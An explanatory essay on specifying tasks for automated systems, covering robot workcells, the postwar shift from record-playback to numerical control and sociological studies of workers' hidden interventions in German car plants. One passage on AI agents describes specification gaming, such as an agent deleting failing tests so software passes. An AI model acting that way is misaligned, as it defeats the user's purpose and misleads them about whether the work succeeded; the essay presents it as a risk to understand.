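# What factory robots reveal about specifying tasks for autonomous systems

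## What it takes to give a robot a factory task

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools in a factory. Before it can work, people have to write a task specification, which is everything they give a system to define its job: the goal, the conditions they assume, what to do when those conditions fail, and the test of success. Manufacturers have written such specifications since the 1940s, first for machine tools and later for robots. People who set goals for AI systems now have to do something similar for systems that choose many of their own steps.

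*Industrial Robots*, a reference page of the International Federation of Robotics, follows an international standard in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". An axis is one independent direction of movement, such as the turn of a joint. The arm may be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. It is multipurpose when it leaves its maker, but it has no tool or assigned task. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, the next additions are an end-effector (a gripper, a welding torch or some other tool at the end of the arm) and then the surrounding conveyors, clamps and machines. The robot and its fixtures, conveyors, sensors, controls and safety barriers together make up a workcell.

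### From a request to a running workcell

Suppose a plant manager wants a robot to take metal blocks off a conveyor and put them into a milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating tool. A new employee could start after hearing that request and seeing a few minutes of demonstration. To have a robot do the job, the manager would often hire an integrator, a firm that designs, programs and installs a workcell for a manufacturer. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports that the robot itself accounts for only a small fraction of the total price.

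The integrator has to start with the blocks. A block can lie anywhere on the belt and at any angle, but a robot without a camera closes its gripper at the same stored point each time, so something must bring the block to that point. This is usually a fixture, a device that holds a part in a known position so that a machine can work on it. Two guide rails and an end stop might be enough. Today's Machining World, a trade magazine, describes a tray that holds each part in the correct position for the robot, and mentions vision systems that can locate loose parts instead. The milling machine also needs a fixture, with clamps that open and close automatically.

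Fixtures also narrow what the cell can do, because reprogramming the arm doesn't change them. Cutkosky, Fussell and Milligan (*Precision Flexible Machining Cells Within a Manufacturing System*, 1983) designed a cell at Carnegie Mellon University around robots too inaccurate to load precision parts unaided, so the grippers and fixtures had to supply the accuracy. They expected each gripper or set of clamps to suit only one or two families of parts.

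A programmer then sets the path by using a portable control box, called a teach pendant, to drive the arm to each position that matters and store it. OSHA puts the speed limit for this work at 250 millimetres a second because the programmer may be standing within the arm's reach.

Andresen, in *Design and Construction of a Flexible Manufacturing System Test Bench*, built a small cell of this sort for students at UiT The Arctic University of Norway to mill wooden cubes. A person places each raw cube by hand, and a conveyor carries the finished cubes out. For every stored point, Andresen also chose how far the arm may stray from it, from 0 to 500 millimetres, because a looser path is smoother. His loading program moves the arm from a parked position to the pick-up point, closes the gripper, moves the arm to the clamps, opens the gripper and moves the arm back. The program consists of positions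 and gripper commands and does not refer to the cube.

The robot and the milling machine share a space, so they must move in a strict order. In Andresen's cell a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, keeps that order by exchanging on-off signals with the machines. It opens the two clamps, sends the robot the number of its loading program, switches on the motors, waits two seconds and gives the start signal. When the robot signals that its program has ended, the controller closes the clamps one second apart and starts the mill. Once the mill has finished and parked, the clamps open, the robot runs its unloading program and the conveyor starts. The user manual warns against testing more than one function at a time, because the robot and the mill may collide.

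People also need protection from the cell. Traditionally the robot stands in a cage, which takes up floor space. Sanneman and colleagues describe newer systems that use light curtains or other sensors to detect a person. A cobot, or collaborative robot, is usually a light arm that can work near people without a cage. IFR lists features that make this possible, including rounded contours, padding, and sensors that keep force and speed below set thresholds. These limits can make the robot slower.

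Speed matters because the conveyor keeps bringing blocks. If one arrives every thirty seconds, the arm has thirty seconds for each repetition of the task, including any waiting. This limit is called the cycle time. The arm in Andresen's cell can make a short standard movement in 0.31 seconds, but the controller waits two seconds before each start signal. It does this twice per cube, which adds four seconds to every cycle. Nobody minds this delay on a teaching bench, but the manager of a production line would. The manager would also ask about availability, the share of planned running time in which the equipment is able to run. A cell that is broken down for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift has an availability of 95 percent.

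Last, the integrator runs a site acceptance test and the manufacturer verifies it. According to OSHA, the test confirms that the equipment performs as expected with the site's utilities, machine connections and environment. It can only cover the conditions present during the test. The manual notes that a robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant, and it recommends periodic tests to check that the conditions of use have not changed since installation.

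### Four parts of a task specification

By this stage the manager's sentence has turned into programs, wiring, drawings and a fence. Sorted by what each piece is for, the specification for the blocks might contain the following:

- Goal: move each block from the end of the conveyor into the clamps of the milling machine.
- Assumed conditions: blocks arrive one at a time, the right size and the right way up, against the end stop; the clamps are open and empty; the compressed air is on.
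- Response when a condition fails: if the gripper closes on nothing, try once more, then stop and switch on a warning light.
- Test of success: a block sits firmly in the clamps within thirty seconds, 500 times in a row.

The manager stated only the goal. Everything else had to come from somebody who knew, or guessed, how the job could go wrong.

Some assumed conditions are easy to write down. Andresen's manual specifies a cube width of 42 to 58 millimetres, and a height of 50 millimetres unless the user resets the mill. Other conditions go unnoticed until they fail. Assembly's *How Well Do You Know Your Parts*, a trade-magazine column, describes a television maker whose robot drove screws into the plastic frames of large screens. The robot worked well except for failures that seemed random. An engineer eventually traced them to very hot days, when freshly moulded frames reached the robot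 before they had fully cooled and were still slightly too big. On a 65-inch set the difference could be 0.2 millimetres or more, enough for the robot to miss the holes. An acceptance test in mild weather would not have caught the problem. Adding a fan and 10 to 15 seconds of cooling time solved it.

People who specify a task choose how much to provide for things going wrong, and two loading programs chose differently. The robot maker Rethink Robotics published one for a lathe, in which the arm picks parts from two stacks and detects a missed pick. After two misses in a row, the robot treats the stack as empty and moves to the second one. When that runs out, it signals for the table to bring up more parts. The sequence that Andresen describes has no such rule. If his gripper missed a cube, the arm would still move to the clamps, the robot would signal the end of its program and the mill would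 start cutting. A missing cube is therefore an exception in his cell, meaning a situation that the task specification did not provide for, whereas the lathe program handles a missing part as routine. The lathe rule can still fail, because a crooked part that causes two misses also counts as an empty stack.

Exceptions generally end in an intervention, an action by a person to prevent or repair a failure of an automated process.

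A test of success can check less than it seems to. Andresen needed to know when the mill had finished, so he wrote a script that reads the colour of one pixel on the computer screen and treats a change of colour as the sign. He concedes that the method is prone to errors. Even if it made none, it would show only that the milling program had stopped running, so a badly cut cube would still pass.

### What a worker does without being asked

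Without being told to, a worker at the manager's conveyor who picked up a cracked block would put it aside and perhaps mention it to whoever supplies the blocks. The robot loads the cracked block like any other, because a crack changes neither the block's position nor any signal in the cell.

The integrator could add a camera, but someone would then have to define what counts as a bad block. Robohub, a robotics website, describes this as one of the toughest problems in automating visual inspection, and gives the example of deciding whether turquoise is green. The worker has never needed a general definition because she can tell whether a block is bad by looking at it.

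Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on cases like hers. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and people recognize a familiar face without being able to list the features that identify it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. On Polanyi's account, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on its details. If she turns her full attention to the details, the performance fails.

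Polanyi grants that motion studies, which break a worker's movements into elements, identify some of the elements of a skill and can help in training. But he holds that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every element must still discover the knack of coordinating them. A factory engineer might object that people teach skills all the time, so they must be able to put them into words. Polanyi replies that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. A robot program written out step by step has no pupil to do this, so whatever the pupil would have worked out has to come from someone or something else.

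A robot can sometimes take over a task without anyone putting the operators' skill into words. The column in Assembly also describes a maker of medical devices that wanted a robot to drive sharply pointed screws into recesses several inches deep. Human operators could feel whether the point was in the hole before they started the driver, but the robot could not, and a badly aligned screw bored into the side of the recess. A screw with a blunt point solved the problem by making it unnecessary to feel for the hole.

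Some of what a program omits, though, is forgotten or unnoticed rather than tacit. Any integrator could have written a rough version of "reject cracked blocks" if they had thought of it. The heat of the television frames was also easy to describe, but nobody had noticed it. Asking the workers beforehand can bring out what the engineers forgot, while a fact that nobody has noticed may emerge only once the cell is running. When the knowledge is tacit, asking helps less, and a manufacturer may have to redesign the part, keep a person nearby or try a learned policy, which is a controller trained on data or demonstrations.

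### Why an incomplete goal is a safety question

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, files and websites. Its user may state the goal in a sentence or two, much as the plant manager did, and often no integrator works out the rest, so the model fills the gaps itself. It often does this sensibly, which a fixed robot program can't do. But an agent can also satisfy the stated goal or test in a way that defeats its purpose, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests that fail. A fixed program with a gap in it repeats the same movements regardless, and a well-built fence limits most of the damage to scrap and lost time. An agent can look for other ways to reach its goal, and a more capable agent can find more of them, including some that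 the user would have forbidden if anyone had thought of them. If it also has access to other people's computers, money or data, the harm can spread well beyond the task.

For each case, from the machine tools of the 1940s to the agents of 2026, we can ask what was missing from the written task, who supplied it and what that required of them. The written task for the conveyor job omits the check for cracked blocks. An operator might supply it by looking in on the cell every few minutes, which takes time that the integrator's quotation probably didn't include.

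## Machine tools after 1946, programmed by recording a machinist or by writing numbers

Machine tools cut metal to shape. They include milling machines, which spin the cutter, and lathes, which spin the part. A machinist of the 1940s started from a blueprint and decided on the order of the cuts. He set how fast the machine turned (the speed) and how fast the cutter advanced through the metal (the feed), then worked the handwheels, stopping now and then to measure. The blueprint showed only the finished part, so he had to know how to make it. He had learned much of this on the job, including, according to Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity*, where to look or whom to ask when he didn't know.

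After the Second World War, engineers tried two ways of making machine tools run without a machinist at the controls. Some recorded a machinist's movements and replayed them. Others had a programmer write the movements down as numbers. The second method prevailed, and since the 1980s people have argued over whether it did so on merit.

### Recording a machinist

The historian David Noble (*Forces of Production*, 2011; first published 1984) traces the first method, record-playback, through patents and the recollections of the engineers who developed it. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, began work on it in 1946 and had it running the next year.

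Someone cut the first part by hand or guided a stylus around a template of it. Small generators turned the machine's movements into an electrical signal, which was recorded on magnetic tape. The signal stored each position as a shift relative to a steady reference signal, so stretching of the tape did not spoil the part. For the next part, an unskilled worker would load a piece of metal and start the tape, and motors would repeat the movements to within a thousandth of an inch (about 0.025 millimetres). GE employed some of the best machinists in the world, but the engineers did all the cutting for the demonstrations themselves and did not tell the union about the project.

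Recording a machinist meant that nobody had to describe the skill, a great advantage if Polanyi is right that skilled people can't fully put their know-how into words. Peaslee pointed out that the tape kept even the adjustments a machinist made without thinking, such as those that compensate for tool wear.

However, the tape did not record the reason for an adjustment. Suppose a machinist notices on the fourth cut that the tool has worn and is leaving a shaft slightly too thick, so he moves the tool in by a few hundredths of a millimetre. On playback the motors make the same move at the same moment, so if the tool is fresh, the shaft comes out too thin. An engineer examining the recording would see the move but couldn't tell whether it was due to the part, the tool or a lapse of attention. According to Noble, most promoters of record-playback overlooked this problem. They expected that once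 a good tape existed, production would need only someone to load and unload the machine.

Recordings were also awkward to change. Holmes and Peaslee wanted to erase mistakes, cut out the pauses in which the machinist measured the part, and replay a slow recording at higher speed. At the time of the demonstrations they still had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronism, and they couldn't yet speed it up. Even with those problems solved, changing the part's shape would mean cutting or tracing the changed section again.

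The method lasted longer in robots. The first Unimate, an industrial robot built in 1958, repeated motions through which a worker had guided its arm by hand, and a programmer who stores positions with a teach pendant is doing something similar. (Some robots today also start from demonstrations, but they learn a policy from many of them instead of replaying one.)

### Writing the cut as numbers

In numerical control, a programmer makes the machinist's decisions in advance, at a desk. Hanna (*Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools*, 2023) describes how it began. In June 1949 the US Air Force gave John Parsons, who was looking for a way to make aircraft wings, a contract for an automatic contour-cutting machine. Parsons gave part of the work to a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which took over the project with Air Force money and demonstrated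 a milling machine in 1952.

The programmer reads the drawing, chooses the tools, the order of the cuts and the speeds and feeds, and then works out where the centre of the cutter must go. A cutter 20 millimetres across has to run 10 millimetres outside the outline of the part. A straight edge needs only two points, but a simple controller moves only in straight lines, so the programmer has to replace a curve with many short ones. If n equal lines stand in for a circle of radius r, the largest gap between line and curve is r(1 − cos(π/n)). To keep a circle of radius 100 millimetres within 0.025 millimetres, the programmer needs 141 lines. Someone punches the results into paper tape, which the controller reads to drive the motors, and a trial run on the machine reveals the programmer's mistakes.

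By 1955 the MIT engineers had found that for some jobs this calculation cost at least as much as the machine saved. They responded with APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), a computer language in which the programmer describes the shape and a computer calculates the path. Douglas Ross, who led that work, later admitted that his group had known nothing about programming parts and little about cutting metal.

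Numbers are much easier to change than a recording. A programmer can move a hole two millimetres by changing a coordinate. Numbers are also easy to send long distances. In July 1956 the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop promised readers that a factory on another continent could receive a copy of a tape over the telephone and start making the part at once.

But a numerical program contains only what the programmer thought of, and much of what goes wrong in cutting metal isn't on the drawing. Tools wear down, and cutters vibrate ("chatter") and leave a rough surface. Castings vary in hardness and evenness. A plate that was flat in its clamps can spring into a curve when released. More careful programmers would have helped only so far, because the formal knowledge they needed did not exist. Noble cites a US task force on machine tools that found only "limited know-how" of how tool wear and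 the properties of the metal vary. Machinists had coped without that knowledge by watching and listening to the cut and correcting it as they went.

### What operators still did

The MIT engineers wrote in their final report that a full-time operator "will contribute nothing to the metal-cutting operation" and need not rank above a junior machinist. Parsons's partner, Frank Stulen, remembered them saying they preferred law students as operators, because machinists would not trust the numbers and would tinker.

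The first machines bought by the Air Force reached aircraft plants in 1958. In 1959 they were idle about 80 percent of the time, partly because they broke down and partly because nobody could prepare tapes fast enough. When the machines ran, operators intervened constantly. They used an override control to slow the feed when the cutter chattered or a casting was rough, checked tools for wear, and watched for errors in the tape.

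John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, described the work to his union's newspaper in 1967. One of his tapes was meant to have 80 positions, but a typist had left out the 40th, so the machine went straight from the 39th to the 41st. A corrected tape would have taken about two hours, so he put in the missing step himself. Another tape moved the table sideways while a two-inch drill was still seven inches deep in the metal. The machine threw the drill fifty feet down the shop and knocked off a helper's hat. After that, Glavin made sure he could read the tapes, although he had not been expected to.

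The union was bargaining for higher pay on these machines, so it had a reason to print stories about how much skill they required. But managers' decisions also suggest that operators still needed skill and judgment. Although programs now controlled the movements of numerically controlled machines, TRW, Warner and Swasey, and Boeing all raised their operators' grade and pay after learning that inattention could ruin expensive parts and equipment.

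### Why the numbers won

Noble argues that numerical control won less because of its technical merit than because of who wanted it. The Air Force paid for it, engineers liked working with computers, and managers saw a chance to take decisions away from machinists.

His evidence on the Air Force is strong. Jack Rosenberg, who designed one of the early commercial controls, recalled that MIT's work between 1952 and 1955 had not persuaded any aerospace company to risk its own money on a system. The Air Force then ordered 105 machines, 42 of them conversions of machines it already owned, put them in its contractors' plants and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. Rosenberg estimated that this brought public spending on the technology to more than $62 million. For comparison, Hamilton (1997), in a thesis at the University of Warwick, examines four British projects of the mid-1950s. The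 market they were counting on did not appear, and all four failed.

A rich customer explains how numerical control survived its early years, but not whether managers rejected recording to weaken machinists. For evidence that they did, Noble turns to General Electric, which had lost a bitter strike in 1946, the year the project began. Earl Troup, a GE engineer, told him that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist", including how fast it ran and how much it produced. With numerical control, he said, that control passed to management. A visiting engineer from a machine-tool company joked "Do what I say, not what I do" to make the same point.

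Holmes gave more ordinary reasons. He said some thirty years later that nobody wanted the system. It contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which frightened manufacturing people, and the money ran out before he could finish the features that would have answered their objections. GE also sold its controls only to the builders of machine tools, so many of the workshops that might have liked record-playback never heard of it. Noble reports all this but gives it less weight. He says openly that he wrote the book as a contribution to the labor movement, and much of his evidence about GE comes from memories decades old. That evidence is enough to show that managers were thinking about control, but it is much harder to tell whether GE would have kept a finished, reliable record-playback system.

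His best evidence that control mattered comes from Ford. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in a Ford tool and die shop, taught two machinists a simple way of writing numerical programs and had them prepare tapes for three typical parts. The work cost a fifth as much as the programming office's computer method and took a quarter of the time. The shop used Kuhn's method for a year and a half, until the union insisted that its members should keep the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method. The trial was small and the account is Kuhn's own, but if it is right, Ford gave up a cheaper process to keep the union from controlling the programming. Both methods were forms of numerical control, so the dispute was over who would write the programs.

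Defenders of numerical control can point to parts that no machinist could have demonstrated. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* (1958) explains that supersonic aircraft had to be as strong and light as possible, so their makers wanted to machine whole sections instead of riveting them together. Some of these shapes need five axes moving at once, three to position the cutter and two to tilt it. Nobody can turn five handwheels at once with any precision, so there is no performance to record. Noble accepts this limit but says that more than 90 percent of metalworking is within a machinist's ability.

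A stylus following a template could also extend what record-playback could make. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to mill aircraft skins, and the winning bid used record-playback with templates. The builder switched to numbers before finishing the machine. Someone has to make the template, and every error in it passes into the recording and then into every part. Numbers therefore had a technical advantage for the Air Force's hardest shapes, but this doesn't explain why recording disappeared from the ordinary work it suited.

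Hanna mentions another motive, a shortage of skilled machinists, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had warned about in 1947. The shortage was a good reason for automating, but not for choosing numbers over recordings, since Holmes's boss at GE had promoted record-playback as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists".

### Who may change the program

The journalist James Fallows reviewed Noble's book in 1984 and returned to it that December in The New York Review of Books. He called the history careful and impressive but was far less persuaded by what he took to be its implication, that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and strips them of skill. He was replying to a letter from B. Kuttner, head of the Michigan firm Computer Tool and Die Systems, whose criticism went further. Kuttner argued that the typical user of numerical control was a job shop, a small business that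 makes parts to order, often with fewer than ten employees. He wrote that machinists in such shops both planned and made the cuts, and that he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge.

Fallows doubted that small shops were the main users. In a 1983 survey, 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment was in plants with more than a hundred employees. The smallest plants were catching up, however, and the disagreement is probably partly about dates. According to testimony Noble cites, 95 percent of small businesses owned no numerically controlled machines in 1971. Noble was mostly describing large firms in the years before Kuttner's shops could afford one.

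Even in large firms, office staff did not always write the programs. In 1960 General Motors installed a numerically controlled drill at a Detroit plant and had a production engineer program it. The union objected, and in 1961 an arbitrator ruled that this was planning work the toolmakers had always done and that the company could not simply take it from them. Numerical control thus allowed companies to separate the programmer from the machinist but did not force them to. With recordings, a company would have needed a skilled person at the machine, or at least a good template, for every new part.

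The difference matters most when the task changes. If a designer moves a hole, the programmer corrects a number in a minute or two, while the shop with a recording has to record part of the job again. If the supplier sends harder steel, recording may have the advantage. A machinist making a new recording would notice on the first cut and slow down, but a programmer in an office may not find out until a tool breaks. The operator at the numerically controlled machine does notice and can turn down the feed, but unless he is allowed to correct the program, he will have to do it again for the next part.

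Many operators weren't allowed to change the programs their machines ran. One Boeing machinist was used to planning his own work from start to finish. He could program the machine he had been moved to, but had orders to leave the program alone. A man who installed punch presses told Noble that operators often taught themselves to edit tapes in secret. He had once watched an operator repair a faulty program with a hand punch, filling the wrong holes with scraps of paper from the garbage.

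## What workers do around the robots in German car plants

Operators of numerically controlled machines spent much of their time correcting programs that other people had written. Half a century later, the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer observed and interviewed workers in German factories who were doing something similar for robots. Her most striking case is the body shop of a large carmaker, where robots weld sheet metal into car shells. Pfeiffer (2016), in *Robots, Industry 4.0 and humans*, reports that by 2015 the shop had one robot for every worker. Between 2001 and 2014, its workforce shrank by 32 percent, without layoffs, while automation grew by 25 percent.

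Ninety percent of the workers had at least three years of vocational training, though a visitor might expect only engineers who plan the process and unskilled people who load parts and sweep up. A worker looked after eight welding and handling robots and intervened 20 to 30 times in a normal shift. (The total head count presumably includes several shifts and people with other jobs.) Over eight hours, that is one intervention every 16 to 24 minutes. Each robot needed attention only about once every two or three hours, so someone who watched one for an hour could easily conclude that it ran by itself.

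Most of these interventions came before anything had failed. The 2016 article describes the worker stepping in to prevent technical incidents rather than in response to them. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The ‘Future of Employment’ on the Shop Floor*, says, a little more cautiously, that some interventions responded to disturbances but most prevented them. To know when to step in, workers drew on their training in welding and robot programming. They also had to know what the neighbouring stations were doing, what had caused earlier faults, how worn the equipment was and how the material behaved as the temperature changed.

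All this adds to the cost of running a robot. Pfeiffer cites Horst Neumann, a former head of personnel at Volkswagen, who put that cost at about 5 euros an hour, including maintenance, over 35,000 hours of operation. If a skilled worker costs 40 euros an hour, an eighth of that worker's time adds another 5 euros an hour and doubles the cost, unless Neumann's maintenance figure already includes some of that time.

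The 2016 article does not describe any individual intervention in the body shop or explain how Pfeiffer counted them. Nobody tested the line without interventions, so we can't tell how many were necessary. But on a line of linked machines, intervening can be worthwhile even if most interventions are unnecessary.

### Why small faults matter on a linked line

A car body passes through the stations of a body shop in sequence. When one station stops, the stations after it run out of bodies to work on and the ones before it cannot pass their finished bodies along. If n stations each have availability a, fail independently and have no stock of parts between them, the line's availability is aⁿ. A line of ten stations that are each available 99 percent of the time is therefore available about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). In an eight-hour shift, each station is down for less than five minutes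 and the line is down for about 46.

If the workers become a little less attentive and each station drops to 98 percent availability, the line falls to about 82 percent and loses 88 minutes. Adding ten more stations at 99 percent would have the same effect, which fits Pfeiffer's remark that every further piece of automation makes the whole system more vulnerable. She gives the plant's actual availability as around 90 percent. Manufacturers can reduce the losses by keeping a few parts in reserve between stations, though the reserve takes up space and runs out if the stop is long.

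25 one-minute interventions take a worker 25 minutes. If just four of them each prevent a ten-minute stop, the whole line avoids 40 minutes of downtime.

Faults can also spread from car to car. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, followed nearly 200,000 cars through a major carmaker's assembly plant. One extra defect on a car led on average to about a tenth of a defect on the next, and the effect was still detectable 15 cars later. The economists suggest that a worker who stops to fix one car has less time for the cars behind it.

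### What the assembly workers knew

Most of Pfeiffer's evidence is older than the body-shop case and comes from other factories. It consists of 62 interviews of 45 to 90 minutes at five German companies: three suppliers of car parts, an electronics maker and a small firm that builds special machines. The interviews began in 2006, and group discussions and workplace observations went on until about 2008. In most of these plants, people still did much of the assembly alongside machines and some robots. At one supplier, 90 percent of the assembly workers were unskilled or semi-skilled, so assembly there should have been pure routine if it ever is.

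Pfeiffer was looking for non-routine work and found it at all five. The interviewers tried to draw out descriptions of moments when feel, intuition and the senses mattered. Her summary table rates the importance of four aspects of experience in eleven areas of assembly work. Every cell has a rating, and the lowest is "plays a role". The interviews are therefore good evidence of what this knowledge is like, but not of how much of the working day depends on it.

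Some of what the workers do could be explained on a sheet of paper. One worker described how the switches that detect parts on a conveyor shift out of position. The machine reports that a switch isn't responding, but the switch may be so well hidden that it takes a while to find. The worker then loosens it with a spanner, moves it back a millimetre and tightens it again, because fetching an electrician would take far too long. A map of the switches and two lines of instructions would cover most of this job.

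Another worker had a rule for a robot arm that moves parts from one side of a machine to the other. If a part gets stuck once, the worker adjusts the machine immediately. Otherwise every part hits the side and knocks things further out of place, until they all jam. An integrator could have put that rule into the task specification. Pfeiffer doesn't say whether anyone had asked for it, but she reports that companies often fail to notice such fixes because prevented stops don't count as downtime.

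What experienced workers hear is harder to write down. In a loud hall, they notice a slight change in the overall noise and know that something is wrong with a machine, often before they can say what. They can't describe the sound well enough for a newcomer to listen for it. Pfeiffer doubts that more sensors would replace this skill, partly because sensors fail too, and experienced workers know to check a reading that stays the same for too long. But that check would be easy to program, and software trained on recordings can detect some changes in sound without anyone describing them.

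Handling and adjusting parts often mixes the two sorts of knowledge. A worker at the electronics company explained how to adjust a station: unscrew it a little, see how it reacts, turn it back, and try again. Those steps are easy to write down, but how far to turn is not, because the parts vary and the tools wear. An adjustment that worked on the first try one day may take three times as long the next. Workers also inspect parts as they take them from the bin. "Check for the drilled hole" could go on an inspection sheet, but a metal surface that looks slightly different from usual is much harder to specify.

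When a line starts up with a new part or tool, the written settings may be missing or out of date, often because the company has no procedure for updating them. The workers then find the right settings by trial and feel. They could write these down for the company to keep. Stored settings would help less where the raw material varies or the machine is more than thirty years old, because they would only be a starting point.

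People at one supplier disagreed about how workers should coordinate at its presses, which had cycles of between four and eight minutes. The supplier wanted workers to circulate, each serving whichever press opened next. One worker said this was "just theory", something that worked on the computer. Because the cycle times differed so much, the workers stayed at their own presses and helped one another until these opened. Someone else at the supplier called circulating the most productive arrangement, but said it put people under real pressure. Pfeiffer prints both accounts but gives no output figures, so there is no way to tell who was right. The planners could have learned of the objection by asking the workers.

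Interviews alone might exaggerate how much workers arrange for themselves, but Casas Gonzalez observed something similar at a German electronics manufacturer between 2017 and 2019. Workers there organized themselves outside management's orders to meet unrealistic targets.

The best example of improvement is a machine with forty outlet valves. A tiny crack in any one of them kept the machine from building up a vacuum, and nobody could see which valve was cracked. The workers kept notes, picked the valve they suspected and had it drilled out, but it was the wrong one. They then persuaded their boss to have a mechanic replace all forty every six months, on a Saturday. This turned an exception into scheduled maintenance and removed the need to find the cracked valve, much as the blunt screw had made it unnecessary to feel for the hole.

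Pfeiffer concludes that robots cannot replace the tacit skills in this work, yet much of what her workers describe could have gone into a manual or a program. This may be because she relied on interviews, in which people can report only what they can put into words. Moving a switch by a millimetre is described clearly, but the skill of hearing a bad bearing comes through only as a phrase about a belly ache. The quotations therefore probably understate how much of the knowledge is tacit. They also show that companies lacked a good deal of knowledge they could have got by asking workers. In a later study by Pfeiffer and Lee, engineers were mostly in favour of involving production workers in new technology, but said they lacked the time and the opportunities to do so.

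### Why a smooth shift looks automatic

Lucy Suchman's account of plans helps explain why this work is so easy to miss. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that people use plans as resources while they act. Many AI researchers of the time held instead that a plan determines what a person does, down to the details. A canoeist above some rapids may plan to keep left of the big rock. The plan is useful if it puts her in a good position to respond to the current once she is in the water. She cannot decide each stroke beforehand, because what an instruction requires depends on circumstances that nobody can list in full.

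After the run, though, the canoeist can say that she kept left of the rock as planned, and her friends will have no reason to ask about the strokes. A production manager who reads the record of a good shift is in the same position as those friends. The record shows that the line produced the planned number of bodies and no station stopped for long, and it can look the same whether workers made 25 well-judged interventions or none.

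Pfeiffer found the same effect in the figures that companies use to judge their equipment. Overall equipment effectiveness, a common measure, combines availability with the speed of the machines and similar indicators. It has no term for the experience of the workers, so their contribution appears as a property of the machines. A company that relies on the measure may put its least experienced people on its most automated equipment, on the theory that such equipment reports its own faults. Pfeiffer points out that somebody still has to judge, in a second or two, whether a fault message matters. (Operators can also lose this kind of attention when they have little to do but watch.)

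Suchman's argument was about people, but it also fits a robot and its worker taken together. The program is the plan, which the robot follows step by step, and the worker makes the adjustments that a canoeist would make for herself.

### The dispute over routine work

Labour economists often divide work into routine tasks, which machines can take over, and non-routine tasks, which they can't. Assembly usually counts as routine. The best-known forecast of this period, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 occupations and concluded that about 47 percent of US employment was at risk. It put the probability at 98 percent for people who set up, operate or tend milling and planing machines.

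Pfeiffer finds that figure close to absurd. She points out that the category groups operators, some of whom a plant might well do without, with setters, whom even a largely self-steering plant would need. She also objects that researchers in this tradition call work routine because it looks repetitive, without checking what it involves.

The second objection doesn't quite apply to Frey and Osborne, because their estimates depend on more than repetition. They looked for "engineering bottlenecks", meaning abilities that were still hard to automate: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. In slides about the work, Osborne says manipulation is hard to automate in unstructured environments. An assembly line seems structured, since parts arrive in a known order at known places.

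In the plants Pfeiffer studied, workers helped keep the line orderly. They reset end stops, nudged switches back and pulled out bad parts before they reached the next station. A rating based on a job description takes that order for granted, so it makes the job look easier to automate than it is. Such ratings seem to be systematically too high for jobs in which workers prevent problems.

Such jobs are not necessarily safe, because the number of workers can fall even when the work requires a lot of judgment. In the body shop Pfeiffer studied, the remaining workers were indispensable, but there were a third fewer of them than in 2001. Frey and Osborne estimated what technology might make possible over a decade or two, and they declined to predict how many jobs would actually be lost.

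Employment since then is weak evidence for either side. Ferschli (2025), in *Capitalism without Workers?*, studied the Austrian car industry from 2009 to 2024 and found that growing automation did not appear to have displaced workers. This is consistent with Pfeiffer's view, but Ferschli explains it mostly by other factors, including output, where global companies put their plants, the nature of the product, and compromises between workers and management. *Amazonization of industrial work*, a study of a car assembly plant, suggests that some of the work around the machines needs little experience. It describes growth in jobs that move parts around the factory, which people with few qualifications can learn quickly.

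### How much of the knowledge stays with the workers

The plant that Levitt and his co-authors studied poses a more serious problem for Pfeiffer, because their evidence comes from measurements and hers from interviews. The carmaker had redesigned both the car and the production process, so nearly everyone was starting afresh. In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. The data closely fit the formula D = A·E⁻⁰·³, where D is defects per car, E is the number of cars built so far and A is a constant. Each tenfold increase in E roughly halves the defects.

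Seven weeks after the first shift began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, who had spent one week watching the first. The newcomers started with slightly fewer defects than the first shift and averaged 5 to 10 percent fewer over the year. They should have started with far more if the skill had belonged to the first shift's workers. Levitt and colleagues also calculated that keeping absences low all year would have cut defects by only about 1 percent. They concluded that most of what the plant had learned was by then in its equipment and organization, not in individual workers.

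Pfeiffer complains that they never ask how this happened or who made it possible. That is partly unfair, because they describe a whiteboard where each team noted its problems, and managers who came by about every two weeks to fix those that could be fixed at reasonable cost. They also considered whether the first shift had simply taught the second, but thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, because even perfect teaching would have made the second shift only as good as the first, and it was better.

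Still, somebody had to notice each problem before it could go on the whiteboard. A whiteboard is suited to knowledge that people can put into words, or at least point at. A note that "the switch on the left conveyor keeps slipping" can lead to a better bracket, after which nobody on either shift needs to know about the switch. A worker's ability to hear that a machine is failing can't be passed on that way. The absence figures are also weaker evidence against Pfeiffer than they look, because team members rotated through one another's tasks, so when one was absent, somebody else there usually knew the job. The economists measured defects and deliberately set aside the speed of the line, so their results don't show whether experienced workers prevented stops.

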